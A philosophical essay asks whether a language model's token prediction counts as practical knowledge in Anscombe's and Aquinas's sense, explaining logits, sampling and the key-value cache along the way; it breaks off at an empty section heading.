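# Practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands, and whether a language model's forward pass has it

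## How a language model produces a token, and the question this raises

Practical knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing. A woman laying a table for six knows that she is laying six places, and there are six places partly because she knows it. A guest who counts the places also learns that there are six, but his knowledge is speculative. It comes from the table, and the places would be there whether or not he counted them. The two kinds of knowledge differ in whether the knowledge depends on the thing known or the other way round, a distinction the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took from Thomas Aquinas.

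Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise an odd version of the same issue. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. To write text, a procedure picks a word according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the word after that. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a language model's forecast is used to produce the word it seems to be about.

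Is the forecast the model's knowledge of what it is doing? Like practical knowledge, the forecast seems to be about the output and helps to cause it. But those two features can't be enough. The holes in a player-piano roll match the tune and make the piano play it, and nobody thinks the roll knows what it is playing. Whether a language model has anything more than the roll does depends a good deal on what exactly causes the next word, and when.

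### From text to scores

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but in Jurafsky and Martin's example the German noun *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three, so one step of the model's work may produce only part of a word.

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces a probability distribution over the next token. The program first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step transforms the result at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing list at that position. The numbers computed during the pass are called activations. The numbers that govern the computation are called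 weights; training sets them beforehand, and they stay the same from one pass to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and the list at each position is 16,384 numbers long. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this list represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token by the last layers.

At the top, a final matrix turns the list at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which for Llama means about 128,000 scores. These are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter: adding five to all of them would change nothing. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

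$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary, and the temperature $T$ is a positive number. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose the text so far is "She went to the shop and bought some" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary has only three tokens: butter, with a logit of 3; margarine, with 2; and milk, with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1. Their sum is 28.47, and dividing each by it gives the probabilities in the T = 1 column.

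| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| margarine | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| milk | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but never their ranking. Butter is about 2.7 times as probable as margarine at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as probable at T = 0.5.

### The draw

The network's computation ends there, and the sampler, which is ordinary code outside the network, then chooses the token. In the simplest case, it generates a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select the token. At T = 1, a number below 0.705 gives butter, a number from 0.705 to about 0.965 gives margarine, and anything higher gives milk. The sentence therefore continues with margarine in roughly one run in four, and every activation up to that point is exactly the same as in the runs that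 continue with butter.

Samplers have settings because the two obvious procedures work poorly. Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, produces generic and repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Drawing from the full distribution regularly produces odd tokens that spoil sentences, because each is very improbable but there are many of them. One compromise is to lower the temperature, and another is to exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 and T = 1 in the example, milk drops out, and the probabilities of butter and margarine rise to 0.731 and 0.269.

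Sampler settings do not change the network's forward pass. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, compared 29 of them: greedy decoding, plus every combination of seven temperatures and four truncation settings. It computed the results for all 29 from the stored logits of a single forward pass.

The temperature is not among the network's inputs, which makes it hard to read the distribution as the model's knowledge of its own output. The same logits lead to butter about 70% of the time if the operator has set T = 1, about 88% at T = 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. The network's distribution is in general an accurate prediction of the output only at T = 1 with nothing cut off. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* treats that setting as the baseline and calls it the "model prior". This is the most natural meaning of "output distribution", because everything later in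 the chain also depends on the operator's choices.

### What the next pass can read

Suppose the sampler draws "margarine". The program appends it to the text and runs the network again on "She went to the shop and bought some margarine". This produces a distribution over possible next tokens, such as a full stop or "and". The cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

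*N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes how standard sampling feeds the embedding of the chosen token into the next pass. The word would have the same embedding if it appeared in the user's question, so the embedding doesn't record that "margarine" was drawn with a probability of 0.259.

Later passes use more than the text, however. In every attention layer, the network computes two further lists for each position, a key and a value. The key works as a label, and the value carries the information. At a later position, the network forms a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and takes in the earlier values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how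 this memory works in practice, reports that the new query attends to everything in the cache, from both the prompt and earlier output, and that the pass then adds one entry per layer.

A lot of information moves this way. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculated how much for Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. At the 101st token, a pass draws on 64,000 channels (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They use this count to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who claimed in 2025 that successive passes share only the transcript and similar weights, and that this link is too weak for any one mind to last through a conversation.

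The count shows that a pass can use intermediate results that no reader could find in the text, but it is less clear that this refutes Birch. The cache saves computation but adds no information beyond what the text and weights already determine. If an engineer deleted the cache and ran the same weights over the same text, the model would recompute the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. A defender of Birch could therefore describe the text and cache as a transcript plus a quick way of rereading it. A critic could answer that the actual route of the information matters, and that in an ordinary run it reaches the later pass from the earlier pass's own states.

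For practical knowledge, it matters more which results of an earlier pass a later pass can use. If the pass that ended at "some" computed anything about where the sentence was heading, a later pass can use it, even though the text never mentions it. A later pass can't use the earlier output distribution directly, because the cache holds keys and values from inside the layers, whereas the logits are computed after the last layer and ordinarily aren't used again once the sampler has drawn a token. The cache entry for "some" doesn't reflect the draw either, because the pass that writes it finishes before the sampler starts. So the pass that starts from "margarine" has access to much of what led to the probability of 0.259, and to the fact that "margarine" is now in the text, but not to the probability itself.

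### What might do the knowing

"Does the model know what it is doing?" is not yet a definite question, because "the model" might refer to any of several things.

It might refer to the weights, the files people download when they download a model. The weights hold whatever the system has learned about shops and groceries in general, but they are the same in every conversation. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. The weights could therefore amount to a standing ability to write about margarine, just as a sleeping person still knows how to lay a table, but they can't contain the knowledge that the current sentence is about someone who bought some.

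The activations do belong to the occasion. They also come before the token, help to cause it, and contain far more information than the final probabilities. Dismissing them because the network only predicts tokens would commit what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy, which is to treat the objective that shaped a system in training as a complete description of what the system does. The activations could therefore include a state that represents what the model is doing in some richer way than "butter, 0.705", though this doesn't show that they do. Even if researchers find information in the activations, the network may not use it, and to settle that they have to change the activations and watch the output. In a grammatical example that Millière and Buckner give, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations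 damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. It is uncontroversial that a model can use information of that kind, but a state that amounted to knowing what one is doing would be a much bigger discovery.

The output distribution is the candidate that prompted the question, and it is the easiest to inspect. It assigns probabilities only to tokens, such as "butter" and "margarine", and not to finishing the sentence or telling a story about a shopping trip. It is also complete before a token is drawn, so when "margarine" is drawn, most of the probability was on other tokens.

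Only the sampler determines that the token is "margarine". If practical knowledge were simply whatever determines the outcome, the sampler would have it. That is absurd, because the sampler only compares a random number with a list of thresholds, whatever the options represent. The forward pass determines which token appears under greedy decoding, but not when the token is drawn at random. It would be strange if a model gained knowledge of what it was doing because an operator switched off the randomness, and anyone who thinks the output distribution is practical knowledge has to address that case.

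The last candidate is the whole system of network, sampler, cache and growing text, working over many passes. Philosophers who ask where a mind could be here tend to favor something of this size. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, in which the candidate is the virtual instance, meaning one model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines do the computing. If a service switches models halfway through a chat, Chalmers's thread continues but the virtual instance does not. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the subject is a persona, the character that the model adopts. Birch thinks that if anything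 here is conscious, the only plausible candidates are single forward passes and the physical machinery that runs the model.

Practical knowledge is a separate matter from consciousness, and a single pass seems a poor candidate for having it. People know what they are doing over stretches of time, as when they cook a meal or write a letter, while a pass yields one token. Only many passes together produce something whose parts could be there for the sake of a whole. In the larger system of passes and sampler, the draw is also no longer an outside interruption, because the sampler is part of the system and later passes continue from the token it picks. But "margarine" reaches those passes as a token in the text, which on the face of it puts them in the position of the guest who counts the places.

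## From Aquinas to Anscombe: knowledge that makes its object

Anscombe described knowledge like that of the woman laying the table as "the cause of what it understands", a phrase from Thomas Aquinas. It comes from an argument about happiness that Aquinas rejects in his *Summa Theologiae*, a survey of theology he began in about 1265.

### An objection about happiness

In each article of the *Summa*, Aquinas states a question, lists arguments for the answer he will reject, gives his own answer, and then replies to the arguments one at a time. Anscombe drew on question 3, article 5 of the First Part of the Second Part, which New Advent's *Question 3. What is happiness* gives in English. Aquinas asks there whether happiness consists in using the speculative intellect, which considers what is true, or the practical intellect, which directs action.

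The first objection is that happiness must be an exercise of the practical intellect. The reasoning is that every creature's end is to become like God, and human beings resemble God more through the practical intellect, "which is the cause of things understood", than through the speculative intellect, which gets its knowledge from things.

Aquinas rejects the conclusion. He argues that happiness must be the highest activity of our highest power, and must concern the highest object, which is God. People can contemplate God but can't produce or alter him. They also seek contemplation mainly for its own sake, whereas they use the practical intellect for the sake of action, and act for the sake of something further. Happiness in this life also includes the practical intellect's direction of actions and passions, but only secondarily.

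In his reply to the objection, Aquinas doesn't deny that the practical intellect causes what it understands, and he accepts that this makes people like God, but he calls the likeness one "of proportion". The numbers 2 and 50 are far apart, but 2 is to 4 as 50 is to 100. In the same way, a builder's knowledge can stand in the same relation to a house as God's knowledge does to the world, even though the builder's mind is very different from God's. Aquinas thinks the speculative intellect has a much greater likeness to God, one of "union and information", where "information" means that the mind takes on the form of what it knows. He adds that God's knowledge of his own essence, the main thing God knows, is speculative.

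We can therefore fairly credit Aquinas with the idea, even though the words come from an argument he opposes. But he carries over only a relation between knower and known from God to human beings. The wording also differs slightly from Anscombe's. In the objection, the cause is the practical *intellect*, a power people have even when asleep, whereas Anscombe writes of practical *knowledge* and is interested in what someone knows about a particular thing they are doing now.

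### The builder, the house and the will

Aquinas had already explained the relation in question 14 of the First Part, in the article *Whether the knowledge of God is the cause of things* (online at CCEL). He answers that it is, because God's knowledge is to all creatures what a craftsman's knowledge is to the things he makes. He uses the familiar human case to make sense of God's knowledge.

In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, which interprets Anscombe with the help of Aquinas, Schwenkler (2015) also finds the idea in Augustine, the Muslim philosopher Averroes and the Jewish philosopher Maimonides. Averroes wrote that our knowledge is an effect of its object and changes when the object changes, while God's knowledge causes its object.

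One objection in Aquinas's article draws on Aristotle, who held that the thing known comes before the knowledge and is its "measure", the standard for whether the knowledge is correct. The objection is that knowledge therefore can't cause its object. Aquinas answers that Aristotle's principle holds for human knowledge of nature. Natural things are midway between God's knowledge and ours, because God's knowledge is their measure and they are the measure of ours. A house is likewise midway between the knowledge of the builder who made it and that of someone who learns about it by looking.

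Suppose a builder plans a house with its door in the south wall, but the workmen put the door in the east wall. A careless visitor then draws the house from memory, with the door in the south. The house is at fault for not matching the plan, but the drawing is at fault for not matching the house. Nobody could tell this by comparing the plan and the drawing, because they show the same thing.

Aquinas doesn't think that knowledge causes anything by itself, however, even in God. A form in nature, such as heat, comes with an inclination to an effect, which is why fire heats what is near it. The form of a house in a builder's mind has no such inclination, and a man may know how to build a house and never build one. Aquinas also borrows an argument from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, that the same knowledge "relates to opposites". In Aristotle's example, a doctor who knows how to cure people also knows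 how to make them ill. Medical knowledge therefore can't explain why the doctor cures a patient rather than making him ill. In a being with an intellect, the will has to settle on one effect. Aquinas concludes that God's knowledge causes things "in so far as His will is joined to it".

Aquinas uses the same point to answer Origen, a third-century theologian who had written that God's knowledge that something will happen is not the reason it happens. Aquinas replies that Origen was right about knowledge considered without the will.

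"The cause of what it understands" is therefore short for the claim that knowledge causes its object when the knower also wills that object. The full claim is harder to apply to a language model. An output distribution that favors butter and allows margarine is a little like the doctor's knowledge, because it leaves more than one outcome open until something selects one. But the sampler selects the outcome by a random draw, which isn't an appetite for that outcome. One could look for the inclination inside the network, in whatever makes butter more probable than milk. But on Aquinas's scheme, that might only be an inclination like the one in fire, which heats things without willing to.

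### Object, mode and end

If a builder and a visitor can have the same house in mind, how does practical knowledge differ from speculative knowledge? In *Whether God has a speculative knowledge of things*, another article in question 14, Aquinas separates three respects in which knowledge can be speculative or practical.

The first is its object. Knowledge is speculative in this respect if the knower could not make or do the thing known, as with human knowledge of nature or of God. The second is its mode, the way the knower thinks about the object. A builder thinks speculatively about a house he could build if he defines what a house is and analyzes what belongs to houses in general. He would think about it practically if he considered how to put the form of a house into wood and stone. The third is its end. A builder's knowledge is speculative in this respect if he works out how to build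 a house only because he would like to know.

| What the builder does | Object | Mode | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the stars | speculative | speculative | speculative |
| Defines what a house is, out of curiosity | practical | speculative | speculative |
| Works out how to build a house, out of curiosity | practical | practical | speculative |
| Defines what a house is, so as to build one later | practical | speculative | practical |
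| Works out how to build a house, so as to build it | practical | practical | practical |

Knowledge in the first row is speculative in every respect, because nobody can aim to make what is beyond his power. Schwenkler counts only the last row as purely practical, but Aquinas's wording is looser. He calls knowledge that is speculative in its mode "partly speculative and partly practical", but he also writes that knowledge directed to an operative end is "simply practical", which seems to include the fourth row as well. Either way, he emphasizes the end more than the other respects. God could make many things that he never makes, and Aquinas holds that God's knowledge of them is not practical in respect of the end and is only "virtually" their cause.

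Two of Aquinas's remarks in the article don't fit the slogan that practical knowledge causes its object and speculative knowledge comes from it. He writes that sicknesses fall under a doctor's practical knowledge because the doctor cures them, but the doctor doesn't cause them. He also denies that speculative knowledge has to come from its objects. Human speculative knowledge does, but God knows himself speculatively without taking in anything from outside. *On God's Practical Knowledge of Creation* (2021), a study of this article, attributes to Aquinas the view that God's practical knowledge of creation is contained within his speculative knowledge of himself. So the contrast Anscombe quotes, between causing an object and deriving from it, is accurate for human builders and visitors, but it isn't Aquinas's definition of the two kinds of knowledge.

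Aquinas's definition is closer to what he writes in *Whether the speculative and practical intellects are distinct powers*, from question 79 of the First Part. He argues there that they are the same power. Sight is one power whether it sees a man or a stone, because being a man is incidental to being visible. Similarly, being directed to action is incidental to being grasped by the intellect. The same intellect is speculative when it considers a truth for its own sake, and practical when it "directs the known truth to operation". It directs the movement but doesn't carry it out.

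A person with no plans to build can therefore learn how to lay a foundation, and her knowledge can become practical the day she buys some land, even if she learns nothing new about foundations. So a complete record of what someone has in mind might not show whether her knowledge is practical. An observer would also have to find out what she is using it for.

### The conception Anscombe attacked

Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) converted to Catholicism, studied under Ludwig Wittgenstein and was the chief translator of his work into English. In 1956 she publicly opposed Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One defense of Truman was that he had merely signed a piece of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, her opposition to the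 view of action behind that defense motivated her later work on action and intention.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) argues that one event can have many descriptions, and that a person may be acting intentionally under some of them but not others. In her best-known example, a man moving a pump handle up and down is also poisoning a household. An action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?", asking for the agent's reason, applies to it. One answer that shows the question doesn't apply is "I was not aware I was doing that."

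Anscombe didn't draw attention to her debts to Aquinas. Schwenkler quotes Anscombe's daughter, Mary Geach, recalling that her mother thought crediting him with an idea made people "boringly ignore the philosophical interest of it", whether they were for or against him.

The problem that led Anscombe to practical knowledge starts from the fact that people can usually answer the question "What are you doing?" without having to check. She calls what they have "knowledge without observation", and introduces it with the position of one's limbs. Most people can say whether their knee is bent without inferring it from a tingle in the knee. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces this example to Wittgenstein's late notes. Anscombe insists that this is knowledge, and not merely the ability to say something, because people can be wrong about where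 their limbs are.

It is harder to understand how we know our actions without observation than how we know the position of our limbs. Suppose a man is opening a window, and someone in the next room asks what he is doing. He can answer "Opening the window" without observing anything. But the opening of the window is an event in the world, which other people know about by looking. This raises the question of whether he and they know different things. Anscombe rejects the view that the man knows only his intention, or some inner act of will, and has to look at the window like everyone else to find out what happens to it. On that view, nobody would know without observation what he is actually doing.

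The alternative is that both people know the same event, which Anscombe expressed in the formula "I do what happens". If the description of what happens is exactly what I would say I was doing, then my doing it and its happening are the same thing. She reported that everyone who heard the formula found it paradoxical. It doesn't mean that whatever happens is my doing, and she also rejects the idea that people really do whatever they think they are doing. Similarly, the builder and the visitor in Aquinas's example know the same house.

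In section 32, Anscombe argues that it seems so paradoxical because modern philosophy has an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", in which the facts always come first and a judgment counts as knowledge only by agreeing with them. A philosopher who accepts this conception and also accepts that there is only one event will look for some special way in which the agent perceives it, as though there were a "seeing eye in the middle of the acting". The philosopher finds no such eye, so the agent's knowledge looks either mysterious or unreal. Anscombe concludes that modern philosophers have misunderstood what ancient and medieval philosophers meant by practical knowledge.

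### Two lists

Anscombe's example is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, whereas if the man's own list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe observes that it would be absurd for him to correct this mistake by changing the word on his list to "margarine".

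She limits this to cases where the mismatch alone is the mistake. The man may instead have changed his mind, or the shop may have had no butter. If she went out in Oxford with a list that included tackle for catching sharks, nobody would think she had shopped badly if she came home without it. It would be fairer to say she should have known not to put it on the list.

The same reasoning applies to what people say about their present actions. Suppose a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Anscombe says he made his mistake in acting, because he didn't do what he said. She credits the idea of a mistake in performance, as opposed to judgment, to Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil and successor. Schwenkler thinks she had surely found it in Aquinas too, in the passage about the house. *On The Nature Of Practical Knowledge* argues that another medieval philosopher, the scholastic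 Godfrey of Fontaines, had a strikingly similar account.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now describe the difference between the lists as one of "direction of fit". When a list doesn't match the basket, the detective should change his list, but the shopper should change what is in the basket. Schwenkler, following the philosopher Kim Frost, thinks this label misses that the shopper's list is meant to direct what he does, while the detective's is meant to report it.

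Anscombe points out that the list would have the same relation to the shopping if the man's wife had written it as an order. An order isn't knowledge of what the man is doing, and his wife may not know whether he has left the house. The lists show that a mismatch can be a fault in the action, but they don't show that whatever sets the standard for an action is knowledge of it. A standard also doesn't have to cause anything. If the man forgets his list and buys the wrong things, the list at home is still correct.

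Something can both set the standard for a result and cause it without being practical knowledge. A player-piano roll does both. It causes the notes, and if a sticking key produces a wrong one, the mistake is in the performance, not the roll. A printed list and a paper roll can get their authority from people who know what they want, and an account of practical knowledge has to describe what those people have.

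### Events under a description

Anscombe comes closest to such an account in section 48 of *Intention*, where she uses the phrase from Aquinas. She does not treat the subject systematically. Schwenkler reports that the philosopher of action Anselm Müller counted six characterizations of an agent's knowledge in the book, including that it is knowledge without observation, measures its object, results from practical reasoning and helps to constitute the action.

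Anscombe writes that Aquinas's account is correct, and practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands, when two conditions hold. The description of the event must be of a kind suited by its form to describing an executed intention, and the event must actually be the execution of an intention.

Teichman takes the condition about the type of description to mean that the question "Why?" can apply to what is described. "Eating beef" passes, since someone can eat beef for a reason. He then gives examples of descriptions that pass this test but don't describe an intention anyone has carried out. A man replaces green beans with beef to improve his health. He is eating beef, he knows it, and his knowledge is the cause of what it understands. He might also describe himself as improving his health, but if the diet does nothing, there is no improvement for his knowledge to cause. If the meat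 is actually ostrich, he isn't eating beef either.

Anscombe treats these two failures differently. She writes that people commonly miss what they would finally like to achieve, such as health or pleasure, but that it is "necessarily the rare exception" for someone's performance, under its more immediate descriptions, not to be what he supposes. She is right to say "necessarily", because if people who said they were opening windows were usually doing something else, there would be no practice of asking them what they were doing and taking their answer as the description of it.

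When Anscombe calls practical knowledge the "cause" of what it understands, she means that without it, what happens does not come under the description "execution of intentions" at all. She denies that she means only that it is a necessary condition for producing certain results, as a spark might be for an explosion. Imagine that a sleepwalker carries six plates from a cupboard and happens to put them around a table exactly where the woman in the opening example would have put them. The sleepwalker hasn't laid the table for six guests, because she didn't put the plates down in order that six people could eat. The woman's knowledge of what she is doing is part of what makes her movements the laying of a table.

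Anscombe's readers disagree about whether this makes practical knowledge a formal cause, an efficient cause or both, and about how far the claim extends. Setiya (2016), in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge*, argues that in her view practical knowledge is only sometimes the cause of what it understands, and that people can have it of their past and future as well as of what they are doing now. Teichman agrees that "the cause of what it understands" isn't Anscombe's definition of practical knowledge, but it seems to him to have been Aquinas's. Aquinas's article on God's speculative knowledge counts against this reading of him. There he sorts knowledge by object, mode and end, and extends practical knowledge to the sicknesses that a doctor cures. For both Anscombe and Aquinas, practical knowledge's causal role seems to follow from something more basic about how the knower is related to action.

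### A maker who needs materials

The most obvious difference between Anscombe's agents and Aquinas's God is that her agents need material to work on, while God makes things without any. *Creation from nothing* (2002) explains that Aquinas describes creation as the emanation of all existence from a universal cause, so God gives things their existence and not merely their shape. A cook can crack an egg intentionally only if she knows that it is an egg, but she can't make it one, so this knowledge is speculative. Schwenkler, who gives this example, notes that Anscombe keeps practical knowledge separate from the account of what is happening to the material one is working on. He also cites a passage where Aquinas remarks that people who deliberate take some facts for granted from the senses, such as that "this is bread or iron".

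Materials can also fail. In section 45, Anscombe imagines a man directing the construction of a building without seeing it or getting any reports on it. He has to settle every detail in his imagination, in the right sequence, and give the orders. Teichman and Schwenkler both think that Aquinas's God inspired this figure. If his workers do everything he tells them, he knows what the building is like without having looked at it. But workers can disobey, and Anscombe moves straight on to an ordinary case in which something similar can go wrong. She writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She claims that her knowledge would have been the same if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared.

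This is one of the most disputed remarks in the book, since most people would say that nobody can know she is writing words that aren't appearing. Teichman defends it by reading practical knowledge as the authority to say what one is doing. On this reading, when the chalk fails, others can criticize how she carried out her action but not her account of what she was doing. That fits the man with the buttons, who can explain that he was pressing A and hit B by accident. A serious drawback is that a person could then have practical knowledge of something false. One could keep most of what Anscombe wants by distinguishing her intention, which is the same whether or not the chalk works, from her knowledge that she is writing on the board, which she has only if it does. Aquinas didn't need this distinction for God, because nothing can prevent what God wills.

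The role of the will also changes between Aquinas and Anscombe. Aquinas treats the form in the mind and the inclination to produce something as separate elements, and he thinks knowledge needs both to cause anything. Anscombe quotes the phrase "the cause of what it understands" without that qualification. She recognized that people act because they want things, but she was suspicious of explanations that put an inner act of will before the outward movement, and she looked for what people want in the reasons they give when asked why they are acting. Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* offers a way to compare the two views by suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that speculative knowledge involves belief. If so, an agent's knowledge of what she is doing already includes an inclination, which doesn't have to be added separately.

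Aquinas and Anscombe also differ in what the knowledge is supposed to make. Aquinas's main example in question 14 is a house, which remains a house after the builder has forgotten it. Anscombe is concerned with the act of building the house. If the builder lost all idea of what he was doing halfway through and went on moving bricks about, it would no longer be clear that he was building anything. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Aquinas also holds that the practical intellect directs human actions. But it explains why Anscombe can make the stronger claim that an action depends on the agent's knowledge to be the action it is.

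The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who is trying to make a stack of legible carbon copies and doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If the copies come out legible, he seems to have been making them intentionally all along without knowing it. Schwenkler accepts that human agents can do things intentionally without knowing it, and that they can be mistaken about what they are doing. He attributes this to their having to work on a world that already exists.

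For the same reason, Schwenkler departs from Anscombe in thinking that an agent's knowledge of her action can rest partly on perception. Someone writing on a board can look to check that the chalk is working, and it would be odd if looking made her a spectator of her own writing. He focuses on what she uses the knowledge for. A shopper who means to buy butter and sees that he has picked up margarine will put it back, unless he changes his mind about what to buy, whereas someone who picked up the packet only to find out what was in it will correct his belief about its contents.

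## What kind of cause practical knowledge is

The shopper who puts back the margarine changes what ends up in his basket, so what he knows about his own shopping seems to be a cause in the ordinary sense. But Anscombe claimed that without practical knowledge, what happens is not the execution of an intention, which sounds like a claim about what sort of event it is. In Aristotle's terms, the question is whether practical knowledge is an efficient cause, which brings a thing about, as a push brings about a movement, or a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as a plan makes a set of movements the baking of a cake. Philosophers still disagree about which it is, and about which Anscombe meant.

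### One movement, several possible actions

Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, starts with an arm going up as the signal for an assassination. The same movement could have been a stretch, a vote or an attempt to hail a taxi. The setting can rule out some of these, since nobody can hail a taxi on a desert island. If the setting allows all of them, it is natural to look for the difference in what the person thinks she is doing.

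On the formal-cause reading, an agent's knowledge determines which of the many true descriptions of what is happening describe what she is doing intentionally. Richard Moran's *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2004) connects this with an early remark in Anscombe's *Intention*. A witness in court could make an "immense variety" of true statements about what a man was doing, but would usually choose the ones the man himself would give without having to look. Moran thinks knowledge of the position of one's limbs, Anscombe's first example of knowledge without observation, is a poor guide to practical knowledge because my awareness that my knee is bent does nothing to make it bent.

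Schwenkler illustrates the idea with a cook called Vashti. She is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast, and she does each of the first three in order to do the next. Without her knowledge of all this, nothing would determine whether she is making a soufflé or an omelette, or breakfast or lunch. No fact about the motion of her hand could make it true that she is moving it *in order to* crack the egg. Anscombe compared actions with writing. Chalk marks make up a sentence only because there is such a thing as meaning something by them, whereas a bag of apples would be one thing even if nobody had ever thought of weighing it.

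Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends a reading of this kind against the suggestion that people know their actions by feeling their bodies move. Feedback from the muscles takes roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, but a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she starts. Newstead also thinks the link between intending and doing is more than a regularity. If people who "intended to raise an arm" generally did something else, we would have no reason to call their state an intention to raise an arm.

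The formal-cause reading may also solve a problem that its main rival, the causal theory of action, faces. On that theory, which owes its modern form to Donald Davidson, people act intentionally when an intention is the efficient cause of what they do and the result matches the intention. Paul repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A speaker intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. His intention caused a result that matches it, but he didn't knock the glass over intentionally. Causal theorists have to explain what was wrong with the way the intention caused the result. A defender of the formal-cause reading can point out that the speaker never understood the shaking of his hand as his way of distracting anyone.

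Whether Anscombe held this view is less certain than its defenders suggest. Campbell thinks she clearly meant a formal cause, not an efficient one, but Paul notes that she never described her theory in terms of formal causation. Her remark that practical knowledge is more than a necessary condition for producing certain results is consistent with its also helping to produce them.

### The leaves

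Early in *Intention*, Anscombe recalls some notes on a lecture in which Wittgenstein imagined leaves saying "Now I'll go this way ... now I'll go that way" while the wind blew them about. She found the analogy with human intentions unsatisfactory because the leaves would have moved the same way if they had said nothing.

Schwenkler uses the leaves to challenge the formal-cause reading. Suppose one leaf thinks that it is crossing the yard in order to reach the pond, and the wind happens to carry it there. The thought has a means-end order and fits what happens. If practical knowledge only had to supply a form, it is hard to see why this leaf wouldn't be crossing the yard in order to reach the pond. Schwenkler doesn't believe that anyone who favors the formal-cause reading would accept this, and a defender can reply that the leaf's thought isn't practical. But the defender must then explain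 what makes a thought practical, and "it supplies the form of an action" can't be the full explanation.

Schwenkler finds the missing part in Aquinas, who holds that practical knowledge must concern something in the knower's power. The leaf has no power over where it goes. But power isn't enough, as Anscombe shows with a man who is pushed down a bank and happily lets himself slide. He knows he is sliding and may be able to stop, but he isn't sliding intentionally. He might even work out how to shift his weight to slide further, without meaning to try it. For the sliding to be intentional, his knowledge has to be *for* the sliding, which Schwenkler explains in terms of guidance.

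If Anscombe's man at the pump denies that he is trying to poison the household, she suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work. If he is lying, he will probably be annoyed or try to find something stronger, although he might hide his reaction or give up. His movements also happen to cast a face-like shadow on a rockery. If the sun went in and the face disappeared, he would carry on pumping. He knows about both the poison and the shadow, but only what he knows about the poison makes him adjust what he is doing.

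This makes practical knowledge an efficient cause, and *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter of Schwenkler's 2019 guide to *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant it to be both a formal and an efficient cause. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti keeps using what she knows for as long as she is cooking. This differs from the kind of efficient cause Thomas Hobbes described in *Leviathan*, where a voluntary movement begins as a small motion in the imagination that goes on to move the limbs. Formal and efficient causation are also connected in Vashti's case, because she controls her hand by thinking of its movement as a way to crack an egg.

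I think this is a good answer to the example of the leaves, but it isn't obvious that *knowledge* guides the action. The shopper holding margarine doesn't know that he is buying butter, since he isn't. His intention to buy butter, together with an ordinary perception of the packet, is enough to make him put it back. Schwenkler can reply that when the shopper does have the butter, knowing that he has it lets him move on to the next item. But a thermostat also uses a reading of the room's temperature to control that temperature. Schwenkler leaves open whether having a practical aim consists only of causal connections of this kind or requires something more.

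### Reliability and skill

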